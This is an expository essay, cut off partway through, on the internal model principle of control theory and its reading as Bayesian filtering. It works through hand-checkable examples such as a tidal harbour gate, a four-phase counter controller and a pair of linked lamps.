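# The Internal Model Principle Read as Bayesian Filtering

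## What a regulator is, and what it could mean for it to contain a model

The internal model principle is a family of theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on target despite disturbances. A regulator, or controller, is whatever keeps the system on target, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 °C or an animal that holds its own body temperature steady. According to the theorems, a regulator that cancels disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a model of whatever produces them. Control theorists proved the first of these theorems in the 1970s, for linear systems. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) showed that such a regulator can also be described as having internal states that represent beliefs about its surroundings and change as Bayesian statistics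 prescribes. Both results depend on what "contain a model" means, and a regulator small enough to check by hand shows why that is hard to define.

### A gate that keeps a basin from flooding

For example, a harbour basin might have a small river running into it and a gate to the sea. The gate has to be shut at high tide to keep the sea out, and open at low tide so the river doesn't fill the basin. Time moves in steps of about six hours, so a day has four steps: first high tide, first low tide, second high tide and second low tide.

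A clockwork switches the gate between shut and open at every step. One sensor overrides the clockwork, but only after a flood. If the sea has come in, the gate's next position is shut; if the river has filled the basin, its next position is open. (Seawater in the basin means that the tide was high one step ago, so it is low now and will be high at the next step.) From any starting combination of tide, water level and gate position, the gate is in time with the tide after at most four steps, and the basin never floods again. The clockwork then moves the gate without any correction from the sensor.

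The gate succeeds, but does it contain a model of the tide? Its mechanism has only two positions and a rule for switching between them, with no tide table and nothing that represents the moon. Yet it stays synchronized with the tide indefinitely without any further contact with the sea.

The standard vocabulary helps to say what is going on. In the version that Baltieri and colleagues use, a *system* has a set of possible states $X$, a set of possible inputs $I$, and an update rule, which is a function that takes the present state and the present input and returns the next state:

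$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{upd}(x_t, i_t).$$

A system without inputs is *autonomous*, meaning that its present state alone determines its next one. Every regulation problem has three parts. The *environment* $E$ produces the disturbances and is autonomous, with a rule $\mathrm{upd}_E: E \to E$. In the example it is the tide, which runs through its four states whatever the gate does. The *plant* $P$ is the thing to keep on target, here the basin, which is normal, flooded by the sea or flooded by the river. Its next state may depend on its own state, the environment and the controller, so its rule is $\mathrm{upd}_P: P \times E \times C \to P$. The *controller* $C$ is the gate with its clockwork, and its rule is $\mathrm{upd}_C: C \times P \to C$. Nothing outside these three acts on them, so together they form one larger autonomous system, with 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 joint states. The designer marks some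 joint states as desired, in this case those with a normal basin. The controller regulates if the whole system, wherever it starts, eventually enters the desired states and stays there.

### Two senses of "model"

One way to find a model in the gate is to look for a simplified copy of the tide. Each tide can be paired with the gate's position at that moment, so both high tides go with "shut" and both low tides with "open". After the first high tide comes the first low tide, which is paired with "open". Starting instead from the first high tide's partner, "shut", and letting the clockwork flip it also gives "open". The two routes agree for all four tides, so the gate's two states move in step with the tide's four, and the copy leaves out only whether a tide is the first or second of the day. Working models in the ordinary sense are like this. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*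 (Conant and Ashby, 1970) mentions an electrical network whose currents follow, in real time, the flow of underground water in Arizona.

The other way is to treat the gate's states as standing for beliefs. "Shut" stands for the belief that the tide is high, and "open" for the belief that it is low. A person who believed the tide was high and knew how tides work would conclude that the next tide will be low, and the clockwork does move next to "open", the position that stands for that conclusion. This is the sense of "model" in Bayesian accounts of the brain, where an internal state encodes what an organism believes about something hidden from it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) distinguish *being* a model, as with the copy, from *having* one, as with the belief, using phrases borrowed from the cognitive scientists Seth and Tsakiris.

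In the gate example, containing a copy of a system and holding beliefs about it can look like the same thing. They differ once evidence comes in. A copy runs alongside the original without needing any input from it, whereas beliefs should change in response to evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard for whether they change correctly.

### Bayes' rule and one step of filtering

Suppose the harbour master wants to know whether the river upstream is swollen or low. She cannot see it and has only a gauge, which is right nine times out of ten. Before reading the gauge she gives "swollen" a probability of 0.25. Then the gauge reads "raised". Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that reading under the hypothesis, and to divide by the total:

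$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(x)\,P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid x')}.$$

For "swollen" the product is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and for "low" it is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The total is 0.3, so the new probability of "swollen" is 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75. Statisticians call the belief before the reading the *prior* and the belief after it the *posterior*.

That calculation treats the river as if it stood still. *Bayesian filtering* is the same procedure for a hidden state that changes between observations. Say that in each step a swollen river stays swollen with probability 0.8 and a low river swells with probability 0.2. The probability that the river will be swollen when the next reading comes is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, and this is the prior for that reading. If the gauge now reads "normal", the same two moves take 0.65 down to about 0.17 and then, once the river has had time to change,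 back up to about 0.30. Baltieri and colleagues write the whole step as one formula. Let $\kappa(y, x \mid x')$ be the probability that a river in state $x'$ gives the reading $y$ and then moves to state $x$. The belief $p$ turns into

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\kappa(y, x \mid x')}{\sum_{x',x''} p(x')\,\kappa(y, x'' \mid x')}.$$

The harbour master can throw away her old gauge readings because the number 0.65 contains all the information in them that is relevant to what comes next. A filter therefore has the form of a system as defined above, with the belief as its state, the reading as its input, and the formula as its update rule. This is why it makes sense to ask whether a physical device, observed from outside, is a filter.

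Both 2025 papers use a cruder kind of belief, which Baltieri and colleagues call *possibilistic*. It is a set of possible states without probabilities. The filtering step is also simpler. It removes the states that could not have produced the reading, then replaces each remaining state with every state it could turn into.

With the numbers above this accomplishes nothing, because a set shrinks only when something is impossible and none of the probabilities is zero. A harbour master who starts with the set {swollen, low} ends with {swollen, low} whatever the gauge reads. The set can shrink if we change two facts, so that the gauge never reads "raised" when the river is low (though it can miss a swollen river) and a swell always passes within one step. Starting again from {swollen, low}, a reading of "raised" rules out "low" and leaves {swollen}. Since the swell then passes, the belief about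 the next moment is {low}. A reading of "normal" would have ruled out neither state, and since a low river may swell, the set would have stayed {swollen, low}.

A possibilistic belief does not distinguish likely states from barely possible ones. That matters if the aim is to describe a brain, but little is lost for a deterministic device like the gate, which involves no probabilities. The belief that goes with "shut" is already possibilistic, since it is the set {first high tide, second high tide}. One step later the correct set is {first low tide, second low tide}, which follows without any observation.

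### Where the two ideas come from

The idea that a nervous system works by imitating the world predates any theorem about it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described the nervous system as a machine "capable of modelling or paralleling external events". Wonham also cites Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the shape he saw.

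Conant and Ashby set out in 1970 to prove that regulation requires a model. In their set-up, a disturbance acts on a system, the system's events $S$ and the regulator's events $R$ jointly determine an outcome $Z$, and the best regulators make the entropy of $Z$ as low as possible. (Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are; it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.) Their proof considers a regulator that, for some event in $S$, sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. If A occurs 60 per cent of the time overall and B 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator picks the A-response more often, so that the split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not among the best. An optimal regulator therefore only uses responses to a given event in $S$ that lead to the same outcome, and the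 choice among them does not affect the outcome. Choosing one response for each event gives a function $h: S \to R$, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

The paper's title refers to "every good regulator", but the theorem covers only the *simplest* optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede that others may do just as well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds two complaints. The proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, as if it could see it perfectly. And "model" means only that the response is a function of the state, so a regulator that outputs the state unchanged qualifies. A regulator that always gives the same response would also qualify, since its response is a constant function of the state. The complaints seem right, and they leave the theorem true but much less interesting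 than its reputation suggests. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator has to store information now and use it later. If it stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally, and the later decisions are varied enough that any difference in belief matters to at least one of them, then what it stores is equivalent to a Bayesian posterior over the system's state.

In error feedback, the regulator reacts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby called this primitive because it can never remove the error completely. Meanwhile, in Wonham's account, engineers were combining error feedback with an internal model of the signal to be tracked, and could bring the final error to exactly zero even when the system's parameters shifted somewhat. His familiar example is the integrator in an industrial controller, which keeps a running sum of past errors. When the error reaches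 zero, the sum stops changing, and its constant value offsets a disturbance that has jumped to a new level and stayed there. The two views are compatible because only the final error is zero, and errors still occur before then, as the gate's first floods did. Reaching zero also requires the disturbance to follow a rule that the regulator can reproduce.

The name "internal model principle" was in print by 1974, as the subtitle of *Synthesis of multivariable regulators* by Sebakhy, Francis and Wonham. Later authors usually cite the 1976 paper by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in *Automatica*. That same year, in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham replaced the linear equations with abstract automata and argued that, given suitable definitions of feedback and observability, a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of the "outside world" to which it responds.

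The belief reading has a separate and much shorter history. In 2021, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor asked when it is legitimate to interpret a physical system as a Bayesian reasoner. They introduced the interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each of the system's states. Biehl and Virgo extended the idea in 2022 to systems that also act on their beliefs (some citations date this workshop paper to 2023), and Virgo developed the underlying mathematics further in 2023. Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo followed with two papers in 2025. The first connects interpretation maps with the internal model principle. The second, presented at an artificial life conference in October, proves a theorem about regulators that does not need the principle's assumptions.

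In the first of these papers, Baltieri and colleagues ask whether cognitive scientists who propose internal models mean the same kind of mathematical object as control theorists do. Artificial intelligence researchers also use the word when they speak of "world models". Baltieri and colleagues say they only take some steps towards an answer. On the face of it, the two objects map in opposite directions. A copy is a function from states of the world to states of the regulator, whereas a belief reading maps a state of the regulator to a set of states of the world, or a probability distribution over them. As far as Baltieri and colleagues know, nobody had formally connected the two before them.

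## The internal model as a simplified copy: Wonham's result restated

Pairing tides with gate positions produced a copy because the pairing agreed with how both change. Baltieri and colleagues turn this agreement into a general definition of a model and use it to restate a version of the internal model principle that Hepburn and Wonham (1984) proved in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*. In that version, a controller must contain a copy of the environment's dynamics if only the error drives it, it tracks perfectly in the limit, and it meets a suitable observability condition. The restatement needs only sets and functions, and it shows which conclusions follow from error feedback alone and which require a further assumption about the environment.

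### When one system models another

A *map of systems* from a system $X$ with inputs $I$ to a system $M$ with inputs $J$ consists of two functions. The function $f_s: X \to M$ translates states. The function $f_i: X \times I \to J$ translates inputs, by taking the present state of $X$ together with the input that $X$ receives and returning an input for $M$. Updating $X$ and then translating the result has to give the same state of $M$ as translating first and then updating:

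$$f_s(\mathrm{upd}_X(x, i)) = \mathrm{upd}_M(f_s(x), f_i(x, i)).$$

If neither system has inputs, this shortens to $f_s(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)) = \mathrm{upd}_M(f_s(x))$.

A map of systems from $X$ to $M$ is a *model* if both of its parts are surjective: every state of $M$ is the translation of at least one state of $X$, and, whatever state $X$ is in, every input of $M$ is the translation of some input to $X$. $M$ models $X$ if such a map exists. $M$ can be simpler than $X$, because several states of $X$ may translate to the same state of $M$.

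Take a counter that runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Translating each number into "even" or "odd" gives a model, since an even number always leads to an odd one and the reverse. Translating 0 and 1 into "early" and 2 and 3 into "late" doesn't. From 0 the counter goes to 1, which is still early, but from 1 it goes to 2, which is late, so no update rule on {early, late} can be right in both cases. Apart from renamings the counter has exactly three models: itself, the even/odd switch, and a system with a single state. (The translation has to carry the counter's cycle of four onto a cycle whose length divides four.)

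A *fibre* is the set of all states that share a translation. The fibres of the even/odd model are {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and these sets will later link copies to beliefs. Unlike Conant and Ashby's function from events to responses, a model in this sense must respect the dynamics, which rules out early/late.

It may look odd that $f_i$ depends on the state of $X$ as well as on its input. The reason is that the environment, plant and controller together form an autonomous system, whereas the controller alone takes the plant's state as input. To treat the controller as a simplification of the whole, the translation of inputs has to look up the plant's state inside the present joint state. A function of the whole system's input couldn't do this, because the whole system has no input to vary. (Formally it has one possible input, which is always the same.)

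Even so, this projection onto the controller is only a map of systems. In any joint state the plant is in one state, so the controller receives only one of the several inputs it could accept, and the condition on inputs fails. In general, any model of an autonomous system must itself be autonomous. This is an obstacle for the internal model principle because a controller that uses feedback is not autonomous.

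The definition is permissive in other ways. A system with only one state models every autonomous system. An autonomous component models the whole that contains it, so the tide models the harbour, including the gate. Baltieri and colleagues single out the *trivial model*, in which $X$ splits into $M$ and a remainder that run without influencing each other. Knowing the state of $M$ then gives no information about the remainder. The even/odd model of the counter isn't trivial, because its remainder would have two states, and two uncoupled two-state systems can't produce a cycle of four.

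### A controller for a disturbance with four phases

The following regulator is even smaller than the harbour gate, with 16 joint states instead of 24. The environment $e$ is the counter from above. The plant is a bit $p$ and the controller is a bit $c$, and they change according to

$$e' = e + 1 \bmod 4, \qquad p' = e + p + c \bmod 2, \qquad c' = c + 1 + p \bmod 2.$$

The target is $p = 0$, and $p = 1$ is an error. The controller bit flips at every step when $p = 0$ and keeps its value for one step when $p = 1$.

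To follow all 16 starting states at once, let $m = e + c \bmod 2$, which is 0 if the controller bit matches the parity of the environment and 1 if it doesn't. The plant's rule becomes $p' = p + m \bmod 2$. Adding the new $e$ and the new $c$ gives $m' = (e + 1) + (c + 1 + p) = m + p \bmod 2$. So after one step $p$ and $m$ both equal the old $p + m$ modulo 2. After another step they are both 0, because two equal bits add to 0 modulo 2.

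| Start ($p$, $m$) | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each row covers four joint states, one for each value of $e$. Every start therefore reaches the target within two steps and stays there, and from then on $c = e \bmod 2$. Writing joint states in the order $(e, p, c)$, the system ends up going round

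$$(0,0,0) \to (1,0,1) \to (2,0,0) \to (3,0,1) \to (0,0,0).$$

For example, the start $(0, 0, 1)$ leads to $(1, 1, 0)$, then to $(2, 0, 0)$ and into the cycle. The plant begins on target but is in error one step later. This happens from four of the eight joint states with $p = 0$, so being on target does not guarantee staying there.

Without feedback, a controller bit that flipped at every step would never change the mismatch $m$. The plant bit $p$ would stay at 0 only from the four starts with $p = 0$ and $m = 0$, and the other 12 would have $p = 1$ forever or at every other step. With feedback, the controller also handles an inverted plant that follows $p' = e + p + c + 1 \bmod 2$. The same calculation works with $m = e + c + 1$, and the controller bit settles on the opposite parity, so it is 1 when $e$ is even.

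### The four assumptions

Baltieri and colleagues' first assumption, the *components assumption*, is the set-up of environment, plant and controller described earlier.

The *attraction assumption* restates the earlier condition for successful regulation in terms of sets. Let $K$ be the set of joint states that are on target. Whether a state is on target may depend on the environment as well as the plant, which allows for moving targets, but not on the controller. The assumption is that $K$ contains a set $S^*$ that the system never leaves once inside, and that the system reaches $S^*$ from every starting state in finitely many steps. In the example, $S^*$ consists of the four states of the cycle.

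Let $E^*$, $P^*$ and $C^*$ be the environment, plant and controller states that occur somewhere in $S^*$. The *autonomy assumption*, number three in the paper, is that the controller runs without input as long as the system is in $S^*$. In symbols, there is a function $a: C^* \to C^*$ such that

$$\mathrm{upd}_C(c, p) = a(c) \quad \text{for all } c \in C^* \text{ and } p \in P^*.$$

The set $C^*$ with the rule $a$ is an autonomous system, which Baltieri and colleagues call the autonomous attracting controller. This removes the obstacle in the definition of a model. In the example, $a$ is the flip, $a(c) = c + 1 \bmod 2$. The assumption holds automatically there because $P^*$ contains only $p = 0$, and a constant input can't make a difference. It also holds automatically for the harbour gate, whose only desired basin is a normal one. The assumption is a restriction only where the target allows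 several states of the plant.

Finally, the *uniqueness assumption* (Assumption 4) is that every environment state in $E^*$ occurs in exactly one joint state of $S^*$. Once the system has settled, the state of the environment therefore determines the states of the plant and the controller. The example satisfies this assumption too; for instance, $e = 3$ occurs only in $(3, 0, 1)$.

### What follows without the uniqueness assumption

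Theorem II.13 in the paper uses only the components, attraction and autonomy assumptions to show that the autonomous attracting controller models the whole attracting system $S^*$.

The proof starts from any joint state $(e, p, c)$ in $S^*$, which translates to its controller component $c$. One step later the controller component is $\mathrm{upd}_C(c, p)$, which equals $a(c)$ by the autonomy assumption. Translating first and then applying $a$ also gives $a(c)$, so the translation agrees with both dynamics. It is surjective because $C^*$ contains only controller states that occur in $S^*$. The condition on inputs holds automatically because neither system has inputs.

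The proof relies almost entirely on the autonomy assumption. The components assumption ensures that only $c$ and $p$ can affect the controller's next state. From the attraction assumption, the proof uses only the fact that the system never leaves $S^*$, so that a state in $S^*$ has a successor in $S^*$ to translate. It never uses the fact that the states in $S^*$ are desired, or that other states lead there. A controller that ignored the plant in a closed set of disastrous states would model those states in the same way. Successful regulation enters the argument indirectly, through the idea that a controller driven by errors has nothing to react to when there are none.

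In the example, the translation sends $(e, 0, e \bmod 2)$ to $e \bmod 2$, and the fibre of $c = 1$ is $\{(1,0,1), (3,0,1)\}$. So knowing that the controller bit is 1 determines the plant's state and the parity of the environment's state. It also determines the controller's own state, because the controller is part of the system it models. Baltieri and colleagues connect this with work on agents embedded in their world, though the self-knowledge here is slight, since any component's state trivially determines itself.

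How much information such a model contains depends on the plant. Suppose we replace the plant with one that goes to 0 at every step whatever happens, and the controller with a bit that never changes. The system then regulates perfectly and satisfies the three assumptions. The frozen bit models the whole system, but only trivially, and it carries no information about $e$. In the original plant, $p$ can stay at 0 only if $c$ has the same parity as $e$, so the original controller bit has to carry information about $e$.

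Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, make a similar point about the internal model principle in general. A system whose output is the same for every input regulates perfectly without containing anything that could generate those inputs. To guarantee an informative model, a theorem needs an assumption that excludes this case, and Theorem II.13 has no such assumption.

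### What the uniqueness assumption adds

Theorem II.15 is the version that goes back to Hepburn and Wonham. Under all four assumptions, the autonomous attracting controller models the attracting environment $E^*$.

To prove it, take an environment state $e$ in $E^*$. By the uniqueness assumption it occurs in exactly one joint state of $S^*$, and we can call the controller component of that joint state $\nu(e)$. Now let the joint state take one step. It stays in $S^*$, its environment component becomes $\mathrm{upd}_E(e)$, and its controller component becomes $a(\nu(e))$. But only one joint state in $S^*$ has the environment component $\mathrm{upd}_E(e)$, and its controller component is by definition $\nu(\mathrm{upd}_E(e))$. Hence

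$$\nu(\mathrm{upd}_E(e)) = a(\nu(e)),$$

which is the condition for a map between autonomous systems. The function $\nu$ is surjective because every controller state in $C^*$ occurs in $S^*$ together with some environment state.

In the example, the map is $\nu(e) = e \bmod 2$. It passes the check because adding 1 to $e$ flips $e \bmod 2$. For the inverted plant, the map is $\nu(e) = (e + 1) \bmod 2$. Both controllers have the same mechanism, but the plant determines which parity the value 1 represents.

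The theorem also applies to controllers that nobody has built yet. The four-phase environment has only three models, so a controller that meets all four assumptions for it must pass through one, two or four states once it is on target.

The proof needs only part of the uniqueness assumption, namely that the environment's state determines the controller's state. It would still work if an environment state occurred in several joint states that differed only in the plant's state.

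For constant disturbances, the condition on the dynamics rules out nothing. If the environment stays at its initial level, and the controller's state stays constant once the error is gone, then every function from levels to controller states agrees with both dynamics. Bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards nutrients, is an example. In Bin and colleagues' account of *E. coli*, the methylation of a receptor (a chemical modification) stores the information needed to adapt to a steady concentration of nutrient. The stored value stays constant while the concentration does, so calling it a copy of the environment's dynamics means little more than that both are constant. The interesting part of the model is which stored value corresponds to each concentration.

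### Simplified copies and faithful ones

Theorem II.15 guarantees less than the word "copy" in Hepburn and Wonham's result suggests. In the four-phase example, the controller does not distinguish phase 0 from phase 2. Wonham's 2018 restatement rules out such cases by requiring detectability, which means roughly that someone who watched only the controller's successive states, with the system already on target, could work out which state the environment started in.

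Detectability and the autonomy assumption together make the copy faithful. Suppose two environment states corresponded to the same controller state. Because the controller runs without input, its later states would be the same in both cases, and observing it would never reveal which of the two was the initial environment state. Detectability rules this out, so different environment states must correspond to different controller states.

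The four-phase example fails the test because the controller bit runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on whether the environment starts in phase 0 or phase 2. For such cases Wonham suggests replacing the environment with its "observable factor", the part that makes a difference to the controller. Here the observable factor is the parity of $e$, and the controller bit is an exact copy of it. Under Baltieri and colleagues' definition, the bit is a simplified copy of the whole environment. This describes the same situation, but it lets us keep the original environment and see what the controller leaves out.

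### A bit that does nothing

Suppose we add a second bit $b$ to the four-phase controller. Nothing reads $b$, and it never changes, so $b' = b$. The controller now has four states $(c, b)$ and regulates exactly as well as before, since all starts still reach $p = 0$ within two steps and stay there.

The uniqueness assumption now fails. Some starts have $b = 0$ and others $b = 1$, and $b$ never changes, so $S^*$ must contain states with both values. It has eight joint states in two separate cycles of four, and every environment state occurs in two joint states. The construction of $\nu$ therefore fails at its first step, because phase 3, for instance, occurs with both controller states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

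No other map would work either. On target, the controller has two separate cycles, one between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and the other between $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The environment is a single cycle, and a function that agrees with both dynamics maps a single cycle onto a single cycle. It can't cover both of the controller's cycles, so it is not surjective, and the enlarged controller does not model the environment in the sense of the definition.

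Theorem II.13 still holds unchanged. When the system is on target, the controller's update rule $a(c, b) = (c + 1 \bmod 2,\ b)$ still does not depend on the plant, and the map from a joint state to its controller component is still surjective. The theorem holds because the whole system includes the idle bit $b$, so the bit has something to correspond to, though taken alone it is a trivial model of the whole.

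If the idle bit belongs to the plant instead, the uniqueness assumption fails again because each phase has two joint states. But the map from $e$ to $e \bmod 2$ is still a model, because the controller still has only one bit. So the uniqueness assumption is sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion of Theorem II.15.

Idle memory can also be harder to recognize. Suppose we try to copy all four phases by making the controller count modulo 4, following $k' = k + 1 + p \bmod 4$. The plant responds only to the parity of $e + k$. Within two steps the controller settles on either $k = e$ or $k = e + 2$, depending on the start. Both keep the plant at 0, so no error arises to correct the count, and each phase again goes with two controller states. This time there are surjective maps from the environment to the controller, such as the one that sends each $e$ to $k = e$. But that map gives the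 wrong controller state in half of the settled joint states, where the controller has the right dynamics but is two phases off.

### Is it reasonable to assume autonomy?

Baltieri and colleagues call the autonomy assumption quite strong and point out that plenty of control strategies violate it. Their example is error feedback with noise and a target that includes some margin. If the water in a tank has to stay between 49 and 51 centimetres while random disturbances push it up or down a little at every step, a controller that waits until the level leaves this range acts too late. It has to push down at 50.8 and up at 49.2. Both levels are on target, so the controller's next state depends on the plant's even within the target range. An ordinary thermostat also relies on its sensor while the room is within the desired range.

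The argument for the assumption comes from the error-feedback tradition. When the controller measures only the error, and the error is exactly zero, its input is constant and it runs by itself. Bin and colleagues derive this for differential equations. In the steady state, the measurement term in the controller's equation is zero, so the controller alone has to generate the signal that holds the error at zero.

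In his 2018 note, Wonham goes further and argues that robust regulation forces the controller to be autonomous on target. He lets the parameters of the environment and the plant vary and requires perfect regulation for all their values. For a given phase of the environment, the controller's next state must then be the one that goes with the next phase, whatever the parameter values. As the parameters vary, the environment and the plant pass through all their possible states while the controller's next state stays the same, so it can't depend on their states. The argument requires the variation to be rich enough to reach every state, an assumption Wonham calls crucial.

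Both arguments require an error of exactly zero, which is hard to achieve outside linear systems. Bin and colleagues report that for nonlinear systems, zero error under arbitrary uncertainty about the plant seems unrealistic. If the uncertainty has no structure, there is a proof that no finite-dimensional regulator can achieve it. They conclude that researchers should look for designs that are approximate but robust. Such a design leaves a small error for the controller to react to, so the argument for autonomy no longer holds.

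The problem appears in a simple case of the restatement's discrete form. An integrator that halves the remaining error at each step takes an error of 8 to 4, 2, 1 and so on, but never to 0. If the target is zero error, the system never reaches it, so the attraction assumption fails. (Hepburn and Wonham's version avoids this problem because it requires perfect tracking only in the limit.) If we instead count every error below 0.1 as on target, the system enters the target and stays there, but the controller keeps receiving small errors and adjusting its sum in response, so the autonomy assumption fails.

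The components assumption has been criticized less, but it is doubtful for living things. Bin and colleagues note that in biology it is very difficult to think of the plant and the controller as different objects, since the organism regulates itself. They review a theorem by Eduardo Sontag that does not need this division. It assumes instead that the output must react to sudden changes in the input, which also excludes systems whose output never changes. Under further technical conditions, the organism's equations can then be rewritten so that one part receives only the output and can generate the disturbances.

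### Is it reasonable to assume uniqueness?

Baltieri and colleagues find the uniqueness assumption harder to motivate in practice. The idle bit shows that regulation doesn't imply the assumption and that a useless addition to the controller is enough to violate it. A controller that stores anything about its own past for some other purpose, such as a log of old faults, will also violate it.

Engineers nevertheless have reason to want something like it, because in a stable loop the effects of the starting conditions die away. A disturbance then leads to the same final behaviour however the controller was set when it was switched on. In his 2018 note, Wonham calls the corresponding condition internal stability. It requires every initial state to lead into a set that is an exact replica of the environment. He compares the environment to an orchestra and the controller and plant to an "attentive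 but passive audience" whose attention eventually follows the music, whatever they were thinking about beforehand. The idle bit violates internal stability because the effect of its initial value never dies away.

Bin and colleagues treat uniqueness as a special case. They describe the settled states of the closed loop as the graph of a map that may assign several values to one state of the environment. If the map assigns only one value to each state, each disturbance produces a unique steady-state response, and the usual equations for the controller's internal model follow. Uniqueness is therefore a reasonable design requirement for a controller that only has to cancel disturbances, but there is much less reason to assume it holds for anything that regulates, such as a brain.

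Baltieri and colleagues regard Theorem II.13 as the stronger result, since Theorem II.15 follows only with the extra assumption. They are right logically, but the extra assumption matters to whether the controller counts as a "model". Under that assumption, the environment's state determines the controller's, so whenever the controller has at least two states on target, its current state rules out some environment states. Theorem II.13 does not guarantee this, and it holds even for the frozen bit beside a plant that needs no control.

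## When a machine's state can be read as a belief

In the harbour example, "shut" and "open" worked well as names for beliefs about the tide, but the example didn't establish when such a reading is legitimate. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposed a test. An observer specifies which belief each state of the machine stands for and how the hidden part of the world is assumed to work. The reading is consistent if every input takes the machine to a state that stands for the belief Bayesian filtering prescribes.

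### A lamp that keeps track of another lamp

For example, one push button might control both a desk lamp and a hall lamp that is out of sight. In each time step someone either presses the button or leaves it alone, and a press turns each lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. An observer might read the desk lamp's "on" as the belief that the hall lamp is lit, and "off" as the belief that it is dark.

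Virgo and colleagues build such a reading from three parts. A *machine* has states $m$, inputs $y$ and an update kernel $\gamma(m' \mid m, y)$, the probability that input $y$ takes the machine from $m$ to $m'$. The desk lamp is deterministic, like the systems in the earlier sections, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. An *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns each state $m$ a belief, which gives the hidden state $x$ probability $\psi(x \mid m)$. The *assumed model* $\kappa$ is a hypothetical environment with probabilities $\kappa(y, x \mid x')$ like the river's, except that $y$ is the machine's input instead of a gauge reading.

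Of these, only the machine is a physical object, and the observer chooses the other two. In the lamp example, $\psi$ gives "lit" a probability of 1 when the desk lamp is on and 0 when it is off. For $\kappa$, the observer might assume that a press occurs with probability 0.1 at each step and switches the hall lamp, which otherwise stays as it is.

### The consistency equation

The beliefs have to fit the machine's behaviour. When the sets of states and inputs are finite, the *consistency equation* is

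$$\sum_{x'} \psi(x' \mid m)\,\kappa(y, x \mid x') = P_m(y)\,\psi(x \mid m'),$$

and it must hold for every hidden state $x$ and every possible transition, meaning all $m$, $y$ and $m'$ with $\gamma(m' \mid m, y) > 0$. Here $P_m(y)$ is short for

$$P_m(y) = \sum_{x',\,x''} \psi(x' \mid m)\,\kappa(y, x'' \mid x').$$

The left side of the consistency equation is the probability, under the belief at $m$, that the next input is $y$ and the next hidden state is $x$. To calculate it, we multiply the belief's probability for each possible current hidden state $x'$ by the probability that the assumed environment then sends $y$ and moves to $x$, and add up the products. On the right, $P_m(y)$ is the probability of the input $y$ under the same belief, and $\psi(x \mid m')$ is the belief at the machine's next state $m'$. The joint probability of $x$ and $y$ equals the probability of $y$ times the probability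 of $x$ given $y$. So if $P_m(y)$ is positive, the equation holds exactly when $\psi(x \mid m')$ is the correct probability of $x$ given $y$. Dividing both sides by $P_m(y)$ gives the filtering formula that the harbour master used for the river.

Suppose the desk lamp is on and someone presses the button. For $x$ = dark, the left side is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. On the right, a press has probability 0.1 and "off" gives "dark" probability 1, so the product is also 0.1. For $x$ = lit, both sides are 0. The other cases work the same way, so the reading is consistent.

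The press probability of 0.1 could have been any other probability. The reading would also be consistent if "on" gave "lit" a probability of 0.8 and "off" gave it 0.2, because a press turns a belief of 0.8 into one of 0.2. It fails if "on" stands for certainty that the hall lamp is lit and "off" for an even chance. A press in state "on" should then lead to certainty that the hall lamp is dark, but the machine moves to "off", which stands for an even chance.

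The kernel $\gamma$ matters only in determining which transitions are possible. A transition that happens once in a million trials has to satisfy the same equation as one that happens half the time. The real environment doesn't matter, so we can check an interpretation without knowing where the machine's inputs come from.

### Conjugate priors, starting from the other end

Statisticians already use a special case of this structure. Suppose the hidden state never changes, so that it is an unknown but fixed fact, such as the bias of a coin. The assumed model then reduces to $\phi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the input $y$ if the fact is $x$, and the consistency equation becomes

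$$\psi(x \mid m)\,\phi(y \mid x) = P_m(y)\,\psi(x \mid m').$$

Virgo and colleagues call this a *Bayesian inference interpretation*.

A statistician who wants to learn the bias of a coin begins with $\phi$, which describes how flips depend on the bias. Recalculating the probability of every possible bias after each flip would be laborious, so she looks for a *conjugate prior*, a family of distributions such that if the prior belongs to the family, so does the posterior. Members of the family differ only in a few numbers, which she updates by a simple rule after each flip.

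A statistician starts from a model of the data and derives an update rule, whereas Virgo, Biehl and McGregor start from the update rule, which they take to be a physical machine, and ask which $\psi$ and $\kappa$ would fit it. Baltieri and colleagues say that this "inverts" the statistician's account. For a deterministic machine and a fixed hidden state, the condition for consistency is Bart Jacobs's definition of a conjugate prior. Every textbook conjugate prior therefore gives a machine with a consistent interpretation.

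### A tally and a difference counter

The 2021 paper works through two machines that receive a stream of inputs, each +1 or −1. One, the *tally*, counts the two kinds separately. Its state is a pair of positive whole numbers $(i, j)$. An input of +1 takes it to $(i+1, j)$, and −1 takes it to $(i, j+1)$.

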